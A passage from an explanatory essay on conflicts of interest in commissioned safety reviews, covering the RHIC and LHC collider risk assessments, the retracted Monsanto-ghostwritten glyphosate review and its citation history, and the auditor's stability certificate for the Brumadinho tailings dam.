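| The Moon, most favourable assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Exploding stars | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| The Moon, less favourable assumptions | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| The Moon, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

In the first version of their paper, the Brookhaven reviewers gave a weaker limit of about one in 10,000 for the most cautious case, which would allow 600,000 expected deaths. They said this left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they withdrew the phrase and said they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable.

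Dar and colleagues wrote that "it is safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". But their upper limit on the risk, two in a billion a year, shows only that an early disaster is unlikely. If the true risk were that high, the chance of destroying the Earth at some point in those 500 million years would be about 63%.

Kent was careful, though, to distinguish these limits from estimates. If the Moon's survival can rule out only risks above one in 100,000, the actual risk may still be zero. The figure of 60,000 deaths shows how little reassurance that argument provides by itself. Kent compared the risk with the rules for protecting the public from radiation and argued that it should be no higher than about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, even if one places no value on future generations. Calogero would have accepted 10⁻¹², a thousand times more. Neither laboratory had decided what risk was acceptable before it commissioned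 its physicists.

Kent understood that the US government had based its approval of RHIC's start partly on the original report, and knew of no attempt to seek approval again after the revision. In April 2003, almost three years after the revision, Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the original version.

### CERN's reviews of 2003 and 2008

While CERN was building the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which would collide protons at seven times the energy of any existing machine, its director-general commissioned a safety study from six physicists. They published it in 2003. CERN called the panel independent, although one of the six worked there.

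In 1999 the Brookhaven panel wrote that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later several theorists, including Steven Giddings of the University of California, Santa Barbara, calculated that if space has hidden extra dimensions, gravity could be strong enough at tiny distances for the LHC to make one every second. The 2003 panel accepted this possibility but argued that such black holes would vanish almost at once. Stephen Hawking had shown in 1974 that black holes should lose mass by radiating, and that the smallest should do so fastest.

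Nobody had observed Hawking radiation, and in 2004 the physicists William Unruh and Ralf Schützhold wrote that whether real black holes emit it remained an open question. Unruh later told the *New York Times* that critics of the LHC had missed the point, because physics would "really, really have to be weird" for black holes not to evaporate. The LHC was nearing completion, and in 2007 CERN's management set up a second group to update the safety case.

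That group published *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008). According to Johnson, all five members belonged to CERN's theory division, though the report also lists one of them, Igor Tkachev, under a Russian institute. CERN never presented the group as independent. One member, Michelangelo Mangano, was writing a technical paper with Giddings on what would happen if black holes did not evaporate. The group took its conclusions about that case from this paper, so Mangano was helping to review his own work. For strangelets, the group built on the 2003 study and the Brookhaven report, and added measurements from RHIC, which had been running for years by then. The measurements supported some of the assumptions that the Brookhaven panel had made about the Moon.

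CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, which advises the laboratory's governing council, provided the outside check. Five of its members, including the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft, examined both papers in spring 2008, before CERN released them to other physicists. The *Physical Review* then published the Giddings and Mangano paper, and the executive committee of the American Physical Society's particle physics division endorsed the group's report. Peskin, a physicist at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, discussed the new astronomical limits in a commentary for the society. Few commissioned reviews get this much scrutiny, but most of it came from particle physicists. By CERN's count, half of all particle physicists do research at the laboratory.

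The wording grew more confident as the work passed from one group to the next. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever" from black holes. Ellis and colleagues wrote of "no conceivable danger". The committee called their work "proof" and described it as "excluding any possibility" of danger.

Johnson goes too far in listing the evaporation argument among those that CERN abandoned. Ellis and colleagues still offered it first, and presented the astronomical evidence as a safeguard in case that argument failed. Johnson also objects that they cited the Earth's survival, since Giddings and Mangano had shown that it was not enough to establish safety for every kind of black hole. Ellis and colleagues did explain this difficulty, but only several pages after remarking that nature had already run about 100,000 LHC programmes on Earth "and the planet still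 exists".

### White dwarfs and neutron stars

Speed was again the difficulty. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would pass through the Earth at nearly the speed of light. If it carried an electric charge, its interactions with atoms would stop it inside the planet. An uncharged one would fly out the other side, so the Earth's survival would not show that such black holes are harmless. But some black holes made at the LHC might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold.

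In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) calculated how fast black holes would grow in the worst case, in which they are stable, uncharged and trapped inside the Earth. The growth rate depended on the distance below which extra dimensions make gravity stronger. If that distance was less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would need longer than the remaining life of the Sun to do any damage, but if it was greater, the Earth might have less time. The shortest time they found was about 300,000 years, according to Johnson, but they did not consider that a comfortable margin.

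For these faster cases, they turned to white dwarfs and neutron stars, the remains of dead stars, which are so dense that even a fast, uncharged black hole would stop inside. Cosmic rays have been hitting these stars throughout their lives. If those collisions could make dangerous black holes, the stars would have been destroyed long ago, but astronomers can see white dwarfs more than a billion years old. This ruled out every case in which the critical distance exceeds about 1.5 nanometres. Since the slow-growth argument covers every distance up to 20 nanometres, the two arguments together cover all cases.

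Giddings and Mangano assumed that black holes would grow as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in the stars. They also had to allow for the stars' magnetic fields, which slow incoming cosmic rays and can reduce collision energies below those of the LHC. They relied mainly on eight white dwarfs with suitable masses, ages and magnetic fields. Johnson notes that the data for five of them came from a single paper, whose authors could not have known that anyone would use it to judge a collider's safety.

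### Plaga's objection

In August 2008, Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist who worked for the German government but wrote in a private capacity, posted an objection titled *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes*. Plaga (2008) used a published model in which small black holes radiate much more weakly than Hawking predicted. In Plaga's scenario, such a black hole would grow to about a kilogram within milliseconds and then radiate as much energy each second as a 12-megaton bomb. It would hardly affect a white dwarf, so the survival of white dwarfs could not rule out the scenario.

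Within three weeks, Giddings and Mangano (2008) argued in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* that Plaga had made a basic mistake. By their account, Plaga had calculated the power from the black hole's mass using a relation between mass and size that holds only in ordinary four-dimensional space-time, but the black hole in the scenario was far larger than that relation allows. Using the correct size, they calculated a power of about a tenth of a microwatt, smaller than Plaga's figure by a factor of 10²³. Plaga denied the inconsistency in a later version. But Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms, who had devised the model, argued against catastrophic growth at the LHC in a 2009 paper with Sergio Fabi.

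Giddings and Mangano had considered only black holes above a certain mass, because theory becomes unreliable below it. Plaga's second objection was that lighter ones might pass through a white dwarf, and that nobody could calculate whether they would. The objection gave no reason to think that such black holes would be stable, but it was a reasoned dissent about the limits of the method. The reply did not mention it, and Johnson found no answer to it by late 2009.

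Otto Rössler, a chaos theorist at Tübingen, calculated that the Earth might last only about five years after the LHC reached full power. None of the 2008 safety papers cited him. CERN asked Hermann Nicolai, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Gravitational Physics, to comment on the argument. Nicolai found it invalid, and CERN put his comments on a website about its environmental record.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

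In the same year, three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute asked what any calculation of a tiny risk can establish. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argued that such a figure is the probability of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. If X means that the disaster happens and A that the safety argument is sound, the probability that people care about is

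P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Readers think there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of disaster is also one in 1,000. Then

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

The risk is now one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so a smaller reported figure would barely lower it. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists never published odds for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, but Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. Putting that figure in the formula would still give a risk of one in a million.

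Flaws of this kind do occur. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also describe a flaw in the safety case for RHIC that Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, five years after the collider began running. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because people can exist only on planets that have survived.

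But the result depends heavily on P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. The next table changes this number and keeps the others from the example.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 1 in a billion |

In the last row, the possibility of a flaw makes no difference. Ord and colleagues acknowledged that nobody really knows how likely disaster would be if the safety argument were flawed. For the LHC, they supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and that the argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, which they thought too bold to assume without further argument.

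Physicists can reply that a mistake in a proof of safety does not create a danger. Even if Giddings and Mangano had misjudged the white dwarfs, a disaster would still require hidden dimensions of the right size, and the LHC would have to make black holes that failed to evaporate, lost their charge, stayed in the Earth and grew quickly. For example, Tegmark and Bostrom found a real flaw in an earlier safety argument, corrected it, and still put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion a year. The white dwarf argument does not have that flaw, because people would be here whether or not a distant star had survived.

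Like failures in a reactor, these conditions may not be independent. Calogero suspected that the strangelet arguments, most of which depend on how hundreds of quarks behave together, were not independent. For black holes, the dependence strengthens the case for safety. Ellis and colleagues explain that a black hole loses its charge by a process very similar to the one that makes it evaporate. If theorists are wrong about evaporation, the black hole probably keeps its charge, and the survival of the Earth and the Sun is then good evidence of safety after all.

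*A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*, Reason's report on the Oxford conference, describes Ord's argument as intriguing but unpersuasive, because similar collisions have occurred in nature for billions of years. That is the best short reply if the evidence from dense stars is added. The conclusion that the colliders were safe still stands, and among the critics only Rössler and Plaga offered a detailed account of how it could be false. RHIC and the LHC have since run for years without harm, but this is weak evidence of safety because some of the scenarios would take far longer to unfold.

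The points the critics established are about procedure. The laboratories chose the reviewers, and Brookhaven asked for its report only when the machine was almost ready. Calogero wanted such reviews done before spending made a project hard to cancel, even for good reasons. Kent wanted the reviews to include experts with no stake in the experiment, and an acceptable level of risk to be agreed in advance. Calogero acknowledged that the shared-pool problem can make such experts hard to find.

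Calogero proposed appointing two teams, a blue team to assess the risk as objectively as possible and a red team to make a genuine attempt, using sound science, to prove the experiment dangerous. Each would then criticise the other's work. Calogero understood that builders of nuclear power plants already did roughly this, with the planners organising one team and the licensing authority the other. Ord and colleagues also recommended this approach, with repeated rounds of criticism. A red team can include people with strong views because it does not need to be neutral, and its members have no reason to worry about alarming the public.

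CERN's Scientific Policy Committee checked a finished case for safety. Plaga, working alone and unpaid, tried to build the best case for danger, but only after CERN had published its report and a month before the LHC started. Giddings and Mangano found the error in his first objection in 19 days. If CERN had appointed a red team in 2007 to argue for danger, Giddings and Mangano could have had that exchange with it before the report was finished, and the report would have had to include either an answer to the second objection or the objection itself.

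## The glyphosate safety review of 2000 and the papers that cited it

Brookhaven and CERN told the public that they had asked for their own safety reviews, so readers could allow for the laboratories' interest. Monsanto, the American company that developed the weedkiller glyphosate, was much less open about its part in a review of that product. Hundreds of academic papers and dozens of government documents later cited the review, mostly without a caveat.

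Monsanto began selling glyphosate in the 1970s under the name Roundup. Farmers used far more of it once the company had introduced crops that could survive the spray, and in the 1990s this attracted more scrutiny. In April 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published *Safety evaluation and risk assessment of the herbicide Roundup*, a 49-page review of the chemical's effects on people. It listed three authors: Gary Williams, a pathologist at New York Medical College; Robert Kroes, a toxicologist at the University of Utrecht; and Ian Munro, a toxicologist at Cantox, a Canadian consultancy. The review promised a "current and comprehensive" assessment and concluded that Roundup "does not pose a health risk to humans". According to the nutrition scholar Marion Nestle (2026), in *Journal retracts paper exonerating glyphosate (Roundup) from any harm to humans*, its main findings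 were that the body absorbs little glyphosate and does not store it, and that the chemical does not damage DNA, cause cancer or affect fertility. The only harm the review accepted was eye irritation.

### Who wrote the review

In the acknowledgments, the three authors thanked Monsanto's scientists for "significant contributions to the development of exposure assessments" and for many discussions. They said the company had given them complete access to its toxicology archive, and they thanked Cantox for help with the final manuscript. They listed no Monsanto employee as an author and mentioned no payment.

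In 2017 lawyers for people who blamed glyphosate for their non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a group of blood cancers, made Monsanto's internal emails public. In the best-known one, from February 2015, Monsanto scientist William Heydens discussed a new paper to counter the unfavourable verdict the company expected from the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) quotes his proposal to save money "by us doing the writing", while outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". Heydens added that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review the same way.

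Emails written at the time are better evidence of who drafted the review than a passing remark made 15 years later, and The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025) reproduces several. In May 2000 Lisa Drake, who worked in Monsanto's government affairs office, described the review as a publication "by independent experts" and in the same sentence credited it to seven Monsanto employees. Drake praised their three years of "data collection, writing, review and relationship building with the papers' authors", expected the review to become "the" reference on glyphosate safety, and planned to use it to defend Roundup worldwide and to set Roundup apart from generic competitors. In another email, an employee asked whether eight people who had worked on the research could have Roundup polo shirts.

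Drake was thanking the team for two papers, the health review and a companion review of environmental effects, so the message does not show how much of the health review the employees wrote. But *The Monsanto Papers* (2018), an analysis of 141 of the released documents, lists ghostwriting in toxicology journals among several ways the company influenced the literature.

Monsanto has always denied ghostwriting the review. *Ghostwriters, polo shirts, and the fall of a landmark pesticide study* (Jacob, 2025) reports that the company told AFP its involvement "did not rise to the level of authorship", but declined to comment on the emails that suggested otherwise. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, says the review's acknowledgments properly described Monsanto's role. New York Medical College looked into the matter in 2017 and found "no evidence" that Williams had broken its rule against signing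 ghostwritten papers.

Christopher Borgert, a pharmacologist who organised a later campaign for the review, told Undark (2026) that people who know Williams chuckle at the idea of anyone putting words in his mouth. But he also said he would expect Monsanto employees to have given the authors written summaries of the studies, and that there are only so many ways to describe a study. If they did, the two sides disagree less about the facts than about whether such drafting counts as authorship. In a review article it probably should, because summaries of other people's studies make up much of the text.

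### The citation record

Alexander Kaurov, an astrophysicist retraining in the social study of science, and Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, traced what happened to the review in *The afterlife of a ghost-written paper* (2025). They searched academic papers, the edit histories of Wikipedia articles, and Overton, a database of policy documents. They used AI to process the texts because there were too many to read. Kaurov told AgFunderNews that they were studying ghostwriting in general and that the review was "just a random paper" (*Landmark glyphosate paper retracted in random reckoning for a scientific relic*).

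The review ranked in the top 0.1% of academic papers on glyphosate by citations. The number of citations depends on the database. Retraction Watch gives 614 from the Web of Science, while the toxicologist Ian Shaw gives 1,311 in Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years*. Kaurov and Oreskes wrote in Undark's *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* (2025) that the vast majority of papers citing the review did not acknowledge its questionable origins.

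Dozens of official documents cited the review, according to WDET's radio feature *How a fake study shaped 25 years of pesticide policy* (2026). In *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems*, the campaign group U.S. Right to Know quotes a study's finding that most policy documents "referenced it uncritically". The bodies that cited it include the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the European Parliament's research service and the International Court of Justice. In 2011 the Canadian Forest Service used it to answer whether glyphosate causes cancer, and told readers that such reviews were "the most credible and reliable sources of information".

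After the 2017 emails made the ghostwriting known, citations of every kind still mostly lacked caveats, according to the study's abstract, quoted in Nestle (2025), *Better late than never*. In 2024, Health New Zealand cited the review in guidelines for public health officers to support a statement that glyphosate has low acute toxicity, which has no bearing on cancer.

Three English Wikipedia articles cited the review on 1 December 2024. Several editors had tried to remove it or add a warning, but others usually reversed the change. *Is Wikipedia a merchant of (non-)doubt for glyphosate?* (e_mln_e and Bayer, 2025) defends the reversals, since Wikipedia's rules for medical topics give priority to peer-reviewed sources and no such source had refuted the review. Its claim that the review's authors had disclosed Monsanto's funding is less convincing, because the acknowledgments disclosed access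 to data and help from staff, but no funding.

Wikipedia's editors were waiting for action in the scientific literature, but the journal was itself waiting for a complaint. Martin van den Berg, its co-editor-in-chief since 2019, told Retraction Watch that the request Kaurov and Oreskes sent in July 2025 was the first he had received. Kaurov suspected that everyone had assumed somebody else would complain. In 2002, critics had sent Elsevier, the publisher, a more general warning about conflicts of interest at the journal, which mentioned Monsanto. A later analysis found that 96% of the journal's papers on tobacco or nicotine from January 2013 to June 2015 had authors with ties to the tobacco industry, and that none of those papers reached a negative conclusion.

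The counts show how widely the review was cited but don't measure its influence. Shaw notes that a 2016 report by the toxicologist Wayne Temple for New Zealand's environmental regulator cited the review, and concludes that the review influenced the report's verdict. The citation alone doesn't establish this, because Temple might have reached the same verdict without the review.

### How one review comes to look like many

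Suppose a company runs two rat studies of a weedkiller, finds no tumours and keeps both reports in its archive. It then helps three professors write Review A, which becomes the only published account of the studies. Four more reviews follow over the next 15 years.

| Review | Original studies the authors read | Earlier reviews they cited |
|---|---|---|
| A (sponsored) | both | none |
| B (a regulator) | both | A |
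| C (a university group) | one | A |
| D (a health ministry) | none | A, B |
| E (an industry panel) | none | A, B, C, D |

The reviews cite one another eight times, and half of those citations are to Review A. When the panel writes Review E, it can truthfully state that four earlier reviews found no evidence of cancer. A journalist can then report that five reviews agree, even though nobody has examined any rats since the first two studies.

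The effect on a reader's confidence can be large. Say the reader starts with even odds that the weedkiller is harmless, and that a study is three times as likely to find no tumours if it is harmless as if it is not. Two independent studies then raise the odds to

3 × 3 = 9 to 1, or 90%

A reader who treats the five reviews as five independent studies gets

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 to 1, or 99.6%

The remaining doubt has shrunk from one in 10 to about one in 240 without any new evidence. If one of the two studies later proves worthless, the correct probability falls to 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, but the second reader may not notice because all five reviews are still in print. Even 90% is too high if the two studies share a weakness, such as reliance on a laboratory that tends to miss small tumours.

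Some of the later reviews are still useful. The regulator in Review B read both reports, so it could have caught any errors in Review A's account of them. That provides a check on the summary, but it doesn't increase the number of animals tested. The ministry in Review D did not make this check. Anyone who counts reviews, whether of weedkillers or of AI models, has to trace each one to its data and ask who produced that data.

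Citation in the glyphosate literature is partly circular. Williams and colleagues opened their abstract by saying that reviews by several regulatory agencies had found no indication of any human health concern, and government bodies later cited Williams and colleagues. But regulators also had many studies to draw on, and read a good number of them in the original.

### The retraction and the campaign to reverse it

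The journal retracted the review at the end of November 2025. Van den Berg wrote in the notice that Monsanto employees appeared to have written parts of it without credit, and that the authors might have received undisclosed payments. Because nobody could tell which parts the company had written, he could not determine how far it had shaped the conclusions. He also criticised the authors for basing their finding on cancer solely on unpublished Monsanto studies and leaving out other long-term studies that existed by 1999.

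The notice, as Nestle quotes it, describes the missing studies as "unpublished and not available", though some accounts, including The New Lede's, describe them as published research that the authors ignored. The studies belonged to other companies, and Monsanto could not make them share their files. This makes deliberate selection less likely, but it also means that a review advertised as comprehensive covered only one manufacturer's cancer studies.

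Kroes and Munro had died, and Williams answered neither the editor nor Retraction Watch. The main reply came in July 2026, when 66 scientists led by Borgert called the retraction censorship in an editorial, *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026). They pointed out that the editor had identified no error in the review's methods or conclusions, and that later reviewers had seen the missing studies and still found no sign of cancer. They also complained that the editor had apparently never contacted the Monsanto scientists named in the acknowledgments, who could have explained who wrote what.

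That last complaint is fair. The editorial's main argument is weaker, because a journal vouches for a paper's authorship as well as its contents. Drake's email shows that Monsanto valued the review partly because independent experts had signed it. Given the funding effect, readers have good reason to want to know whether those experts wrote all of it. The signatories also cite a 2017 statement by the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) that the company's links to the authors were clear, but EFSA was referring to the unpublished studies that Monsanto had supplied, and a disclosure about data does not reveal who wrote the review.

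Borgert and colleagues rely heavily on two other reviews for scientific support. Helmut Greim, a toxicologist in Munich who later signed the editorial, led the first in 2015, with a Monsanto employee openly named as a co-author. It added evidence by covering 14 long-term rodent studies, including those missing from the 2000 review. The second, published in 2016, reported the work of four "independent" expert panels. It had the same lead author as the 2000 review, Williams, and Monsanto was behind both. In 2018 the publisher corrected the 2016 review and two more of Williams's papers because the authors had not fully disclosed Monsanto's involvement.

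By June 2026 the publisher Taylor & Francis was investigating Greim's review and a 2013 review by Larry Kier and David Kirkland, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026). Kaurov considers these two more important to regulators than the retracted one, and a 2018 document from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cites both. In the 2015 email, Heydens named all three scientists as possible signatories of a new paper, so the email does not show that Monsanto wrote their earlier ones. Kirkland says that he and Kier were solely responsible for their text, and Bayer calls the allegations "absurd". Both reviews appeared in *Critical Reviews in Toxicology*, whose editor-in-chief also signed the editorial.

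Ten of the 66 signatories, including Borgert, declared work connected with glyphosate interests in the previous five years. The journal corrected the editorial two weeks after publishing it. The signatories also disclosed that AI had assembled their summaries into a first rough draft. Readers of the 2000 review learned less about how it was drafted. Van den Berg said that his journal would not reverse the retraction.

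The critics have interests of their own. The Rockefeller Family Fund, which Borgert and colleagues link to litigation against industry, paid for the citation study. Jason MacLean, who joined Kaurov and Oreskes in asking for the further retractions, has been an expert witness for plaintiffs suing over glyphosate. Neither tie affects the citation counts, which other researchers can check.

### The cancer agency and the regulators

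In March 2015 IARC classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Its working group found limited evidence of cancer in people, mainly non-Hodgkin lymphoma, and sufficient evidence in laboratory animals. Later that year EFSA concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to be a cancer hazard, and the EPA and regulators in Canada and Japan also disagreed with IARC.

IARC assesses hazard, meaning whether a substance can cause cancer at some dose, while regulators generally assess the risk at the doses people actually receive. This difference is often cited to explain their conflict over glyphosate, but it does not fully explain it, because the European Chemicals Agency also classifies hazards and declined to classify glyphosate as a carcinogen in 2017 and 2022. IARC also considers only publicly available data, whereas regulators see the full reports of unpublished studies that manufacturers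 submit. Even for the same rodent studies, they disagreed about which statistical tests to use and how much weight to give a rise in tumours.

Each side has accused the other of conflicts of interest. Christopher Portier, a retired US government scientist, advised IARC's working group as an invited specialist, without a vote. Within weeks of the decision, he agreed to work for lawyers who were preparing claims against Monsanto, and by 2017 they had paid him about $160,000. He could not have declared a contract that did not yet exist, but the prospect of future work can also be an interest. He later reanalysed the animal cancer studies, using data from the EPA, the German authorities, an industry review and full laboratory reports released by a court. Readers who distrust his analysis because of the payments can check it against these data, which mostly came from the other side.

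Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment drafted the EU's assessment from a dossier supplied by the companies, including Monsanto, that were applying to renew glyphosate's approval. In 2019 Stefan Weber and Helmut Burtscher-Schaden compared the two texts for a group of members of the European Parliament. They found that in the chapters on published health studies, the institute had copied about half the text from the dossier without telling readers, who could therefore mistake the companies' wording for its own. The institute replied that regulators customarily keep an applicant's wording if they have checked it and agree with it. Burtscher-Schaden worked for an environmental group that campaigned against glyphosate, but anyone can repeat the comparison.

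KQED reported that the released emails offered "hints of a friendly relationship" between Monsanto and Jess Rowland, a senior official at the US EPA. In 2016 the EPA proposed to call glyphosate "not likely" to cause cancer in humans and asked its scientific advisory panel to review the proposal. Industry representatives challenged two of the panel's members, according to *How can the integrity of occupational and environmental health research be maintained*, and the EPA removed one, the epidemiologist Peter Infante. Some of the remaining members accepted "not likely", while others thought the EPA's own guidelines pointed to "suggestive evidence" of cancer. The panel's report set out both positions, but the EPA kept its original wording.

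Three members of that panel, Luoping Zhang, Emanuela Taioli and Lianne Sheppard, worked with two colleagues in 2019 to pool studies of people. They estimated that those most exposed to glyphosate had a 41% higher risk of non-Hodgkin lymphoma. The largest study, which followed more than 54,000 American pesticide users, had found no overall link a year earlier. Zhang and colleagues included it, and much of the increase they found came from smaller studies that asked patients to recall their past exposure. The human evidence is therefore mixed, and the retraction does not change that.

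Regulators say that their own conclusions did not depend on the 2000 review either. EFSA said in 2017 that the review was one of two disputed papers among about 700 references on toxicity in mammals, and that its experts had relied mainly on the original studies and raw data. It added that even proof of ghostwriting would not have changed its assessment. The EPA had cited the review, but a spokesman said in 2025 that the agency had "never relied on this specific article" and that its scientists had reviewed more than 6,000 studies. Reading the original studies is a good safeguard against repeated citation, since an agency that does so need not trust anyone's summary, but it is a weaker safeguard against the funding effect, because manufacturers commission most of those studies too.

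Shaw has doubts about the review and considers glyphosate a likely human carcinogen, but he thinks the risk from residues in food is negligible and that farm workers face a significantly greater one. Melanie Kah, an environmental scientist in Auckland, was glad to see the review retracted but expected the retraction to have little effect on current decisions.

The European Union has approved glyphosate until December 2033. In the United States, an appeals court ordered the EPA in 2022 to reconsider its finding that glyphosate is "not likely" to cause cancer. The agency's new decision was due in October 2026, and it has said that its new assessment will not rely on the 2000 review. Bayer, facing about 65,000 lawsuits over Roundup, proposed a $7.25 billion settlement in February 2026 and maintained that glyphosate is safe. In June the Supreme Court was weighing whether states can hold a manufacturer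 liable for leaving a cancer warning off the label.

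## The Brumadinho dam and its paid safety certificate

The mining company Vale hired the consultancy that certified the stability of its mining dam near Brumadinho, in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais. Regulators who doubted the glyphosate review could go back to the original studies, but the people who worked below the dam had no such way to check its certificate.

The B1 dam held tailings, the wet, fine-grained waste from processing iron ore. It was 86 metres high and dated from 1976. Vale had acquired it in 2001 and no longer used it, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Justiça inicia audiências sobre rompimento de barragem em Brumadinho* (2026). At 12:28 on 25 January 2019 it collapsed and released about 12 million cubic metres of mud, which crushed a dining hall and swept through the countryside below. The collapse killed 270 people. The victims' families count 272 because two of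 the women killed were pregnant, according to Estado de Minas' *Ex-presidente da Vale volta a ser réu em ações pelo desastre* (2026). Two engineers contracted to inspect the dam were among the first people the police arrested, according to the case study *Feijão Dam B-1 (Brazil, 2019)*.

Brazilian rules required Vale to send the National Mining Agency regular declarations that the dam was stable, signed by the company and an outside auditor. Without one, Vale had to stop operating the dam. The agency also used the declarations to decide which dams to inspect first, so a favourable one made an inspection less likely. The Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, signed favourable declarations for B1 on 13 June and 26 September 2018.

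Brazil's federal anti-corruption authority, the Comptroller General (CGU), investigated those two declarations. A commission of CGU officials concluded in its *Relatório Final* that TÜV SÜD had issued them fraudulently. The commission is not a court, and it acknowledged that much of its evidence was circumstantial. It examined whether TÜV SÜD had deceived the mining agency, and deliberately did not decide whether the declarations contributed to the collapse.

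### Liquefaction and the factor of safety

Engineers measure a dam's stability by its factor of safety, which is the strength that resists collapse divided by the load that pushes the dam towards it. At a factor of 1, the two are equal. Engineers insist on more than 1 because they can only estimate how strong the inside of a dam is.

The strength of wet tailings depends on how quickly the load on them changes. If the load rises slowly, the water between the grains drains away and the grains keep pressing against each other, which holds the material together. If the load rises faster than the water can escape, which engineers call the undrained condition, the water pressure pushes the grains apart and weakens the material. In the worst case, the tailings liquefy, meaning they suddenly start to flow like a thick liquid.

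B1 was vulnerable because its owners had built it by the upstream method, raising the dam in stages that rested partly on tailings already deposited behind it. This method takes less material and costs less, but it makes the dam depend on the strength of those tailings. Records of poor internal drainage and a high water level at B1 went back to at least 1995.

TÜV SÜD calculated a safety factor of 1.09 for the undrained condition. The usual minimum was 1.3, which outside specialists had also recommended at Vale's own expert meetings on dam safety. TÜV SÜD used a minimum of 1.05 instead, so the dam passed.

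The next table shows how much these differences matter. Its last column is based on the illustrative assumption that errors in the estimated strength follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10%.

| | Factor of safety | Loss of strength that brings it down to 1 | Chance that the true factor is below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum used by TÜV SÜD | 1.05 | 4.8% | 32% |
| TÜV SÜD's result for B1 | 1.09 | 8.3% | 20% |
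| Usual minimum | 1.30 | 23% | 1% |

The last column gives the chance that the dam would fail if something loaded the tailings too fast for them to drain, not the chance that it would collapse in a given year. Under such loading, a dam with a calculated safety factor of 1.09 would be about 20 times as likely to fail as one that just met the usual minimum. TÜV SÜD argued that the Brazilian engineering standard required only a single calculated safety factor, not an analysis of probabilities.

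### Where the lower minimum came from

The CGU commission accepted that the standard in force in 2018 let the auditor choose the minimum for liquefaction. The federal police's experts thought the auditor still had to stay within good engineering practice. To justify 1.05, TÜV SÜD cited a 2015 paper by the engineers Leshchinsky and Ambauen. But according to the geologist Maria Regina Moretti, who gave evidence to the police, the paper compares two ways of calculating the stability of slopes and sets no minimum for either. Moretti added that TÜV SÜD had used the older method for B1 and so should have compared its result with the traditional minimums.

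Rodrigo Barbosa was an engineer at Potamos, a consultancy that had worked alongside TÜV SÜD for Vale. He told the police that he had searched widely and found no minimum close to 1.05. He telephoned Makoto Namba, the TÜV SÜD engineer who signed the declarations, and spoke to him harshly. According to Barbosa, Namba said he had to lower the minimum because otherwise the dam would not pass. This is one engineer's account of a private conversation, but the commission also noted that TÜV SÜD's defence named no other project, regulator or engineering body that had used 1.05.

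TÜV SÜD argued that it had acted in good faith, since its cautious assumptions had produced a lower safety factor than earlier audits. The commission agreed that the assumptions were cautious. The case is unusual because the auditor apparently calculated the factor honestly and then changed the standard for passing. If Brazil had fixed the minimum in advance, as Kent wanted for collider risks, and chosen the usual 1.3, the dam would not have passed under TÜV SÜD's own calculation.

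### How Vale changed consultants

Vale replaced its previous auditor, the engineering company Tractebel, with TÜV SÜD for the June 2018 declaration. It also chose TÜV SÜD over Potamos for further technical work on the dam. Potamos had been TÜV SÜD's partner in a consortium that put a monetary value on the risks of Vale's dams. The commission treated both decisions as evidence of opinion shopping, meaning that Vale was looking for a firm that would certify the dam whatever its real condition.

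TÜV SÜD said that Vale had found Potamos's bid too expensive and that the consortium ended because its contract was complete. It added that mining companies often change auditors, that Tractebel had merely copied earlier results, and that TÜV SÜD's own calculations were less favourable to Vale. The last point has some force, since a company shopping for a favourable opinion would not want a lower safety factor. But Vale needed a signed declaration, and TÜV SÜD supplied it.

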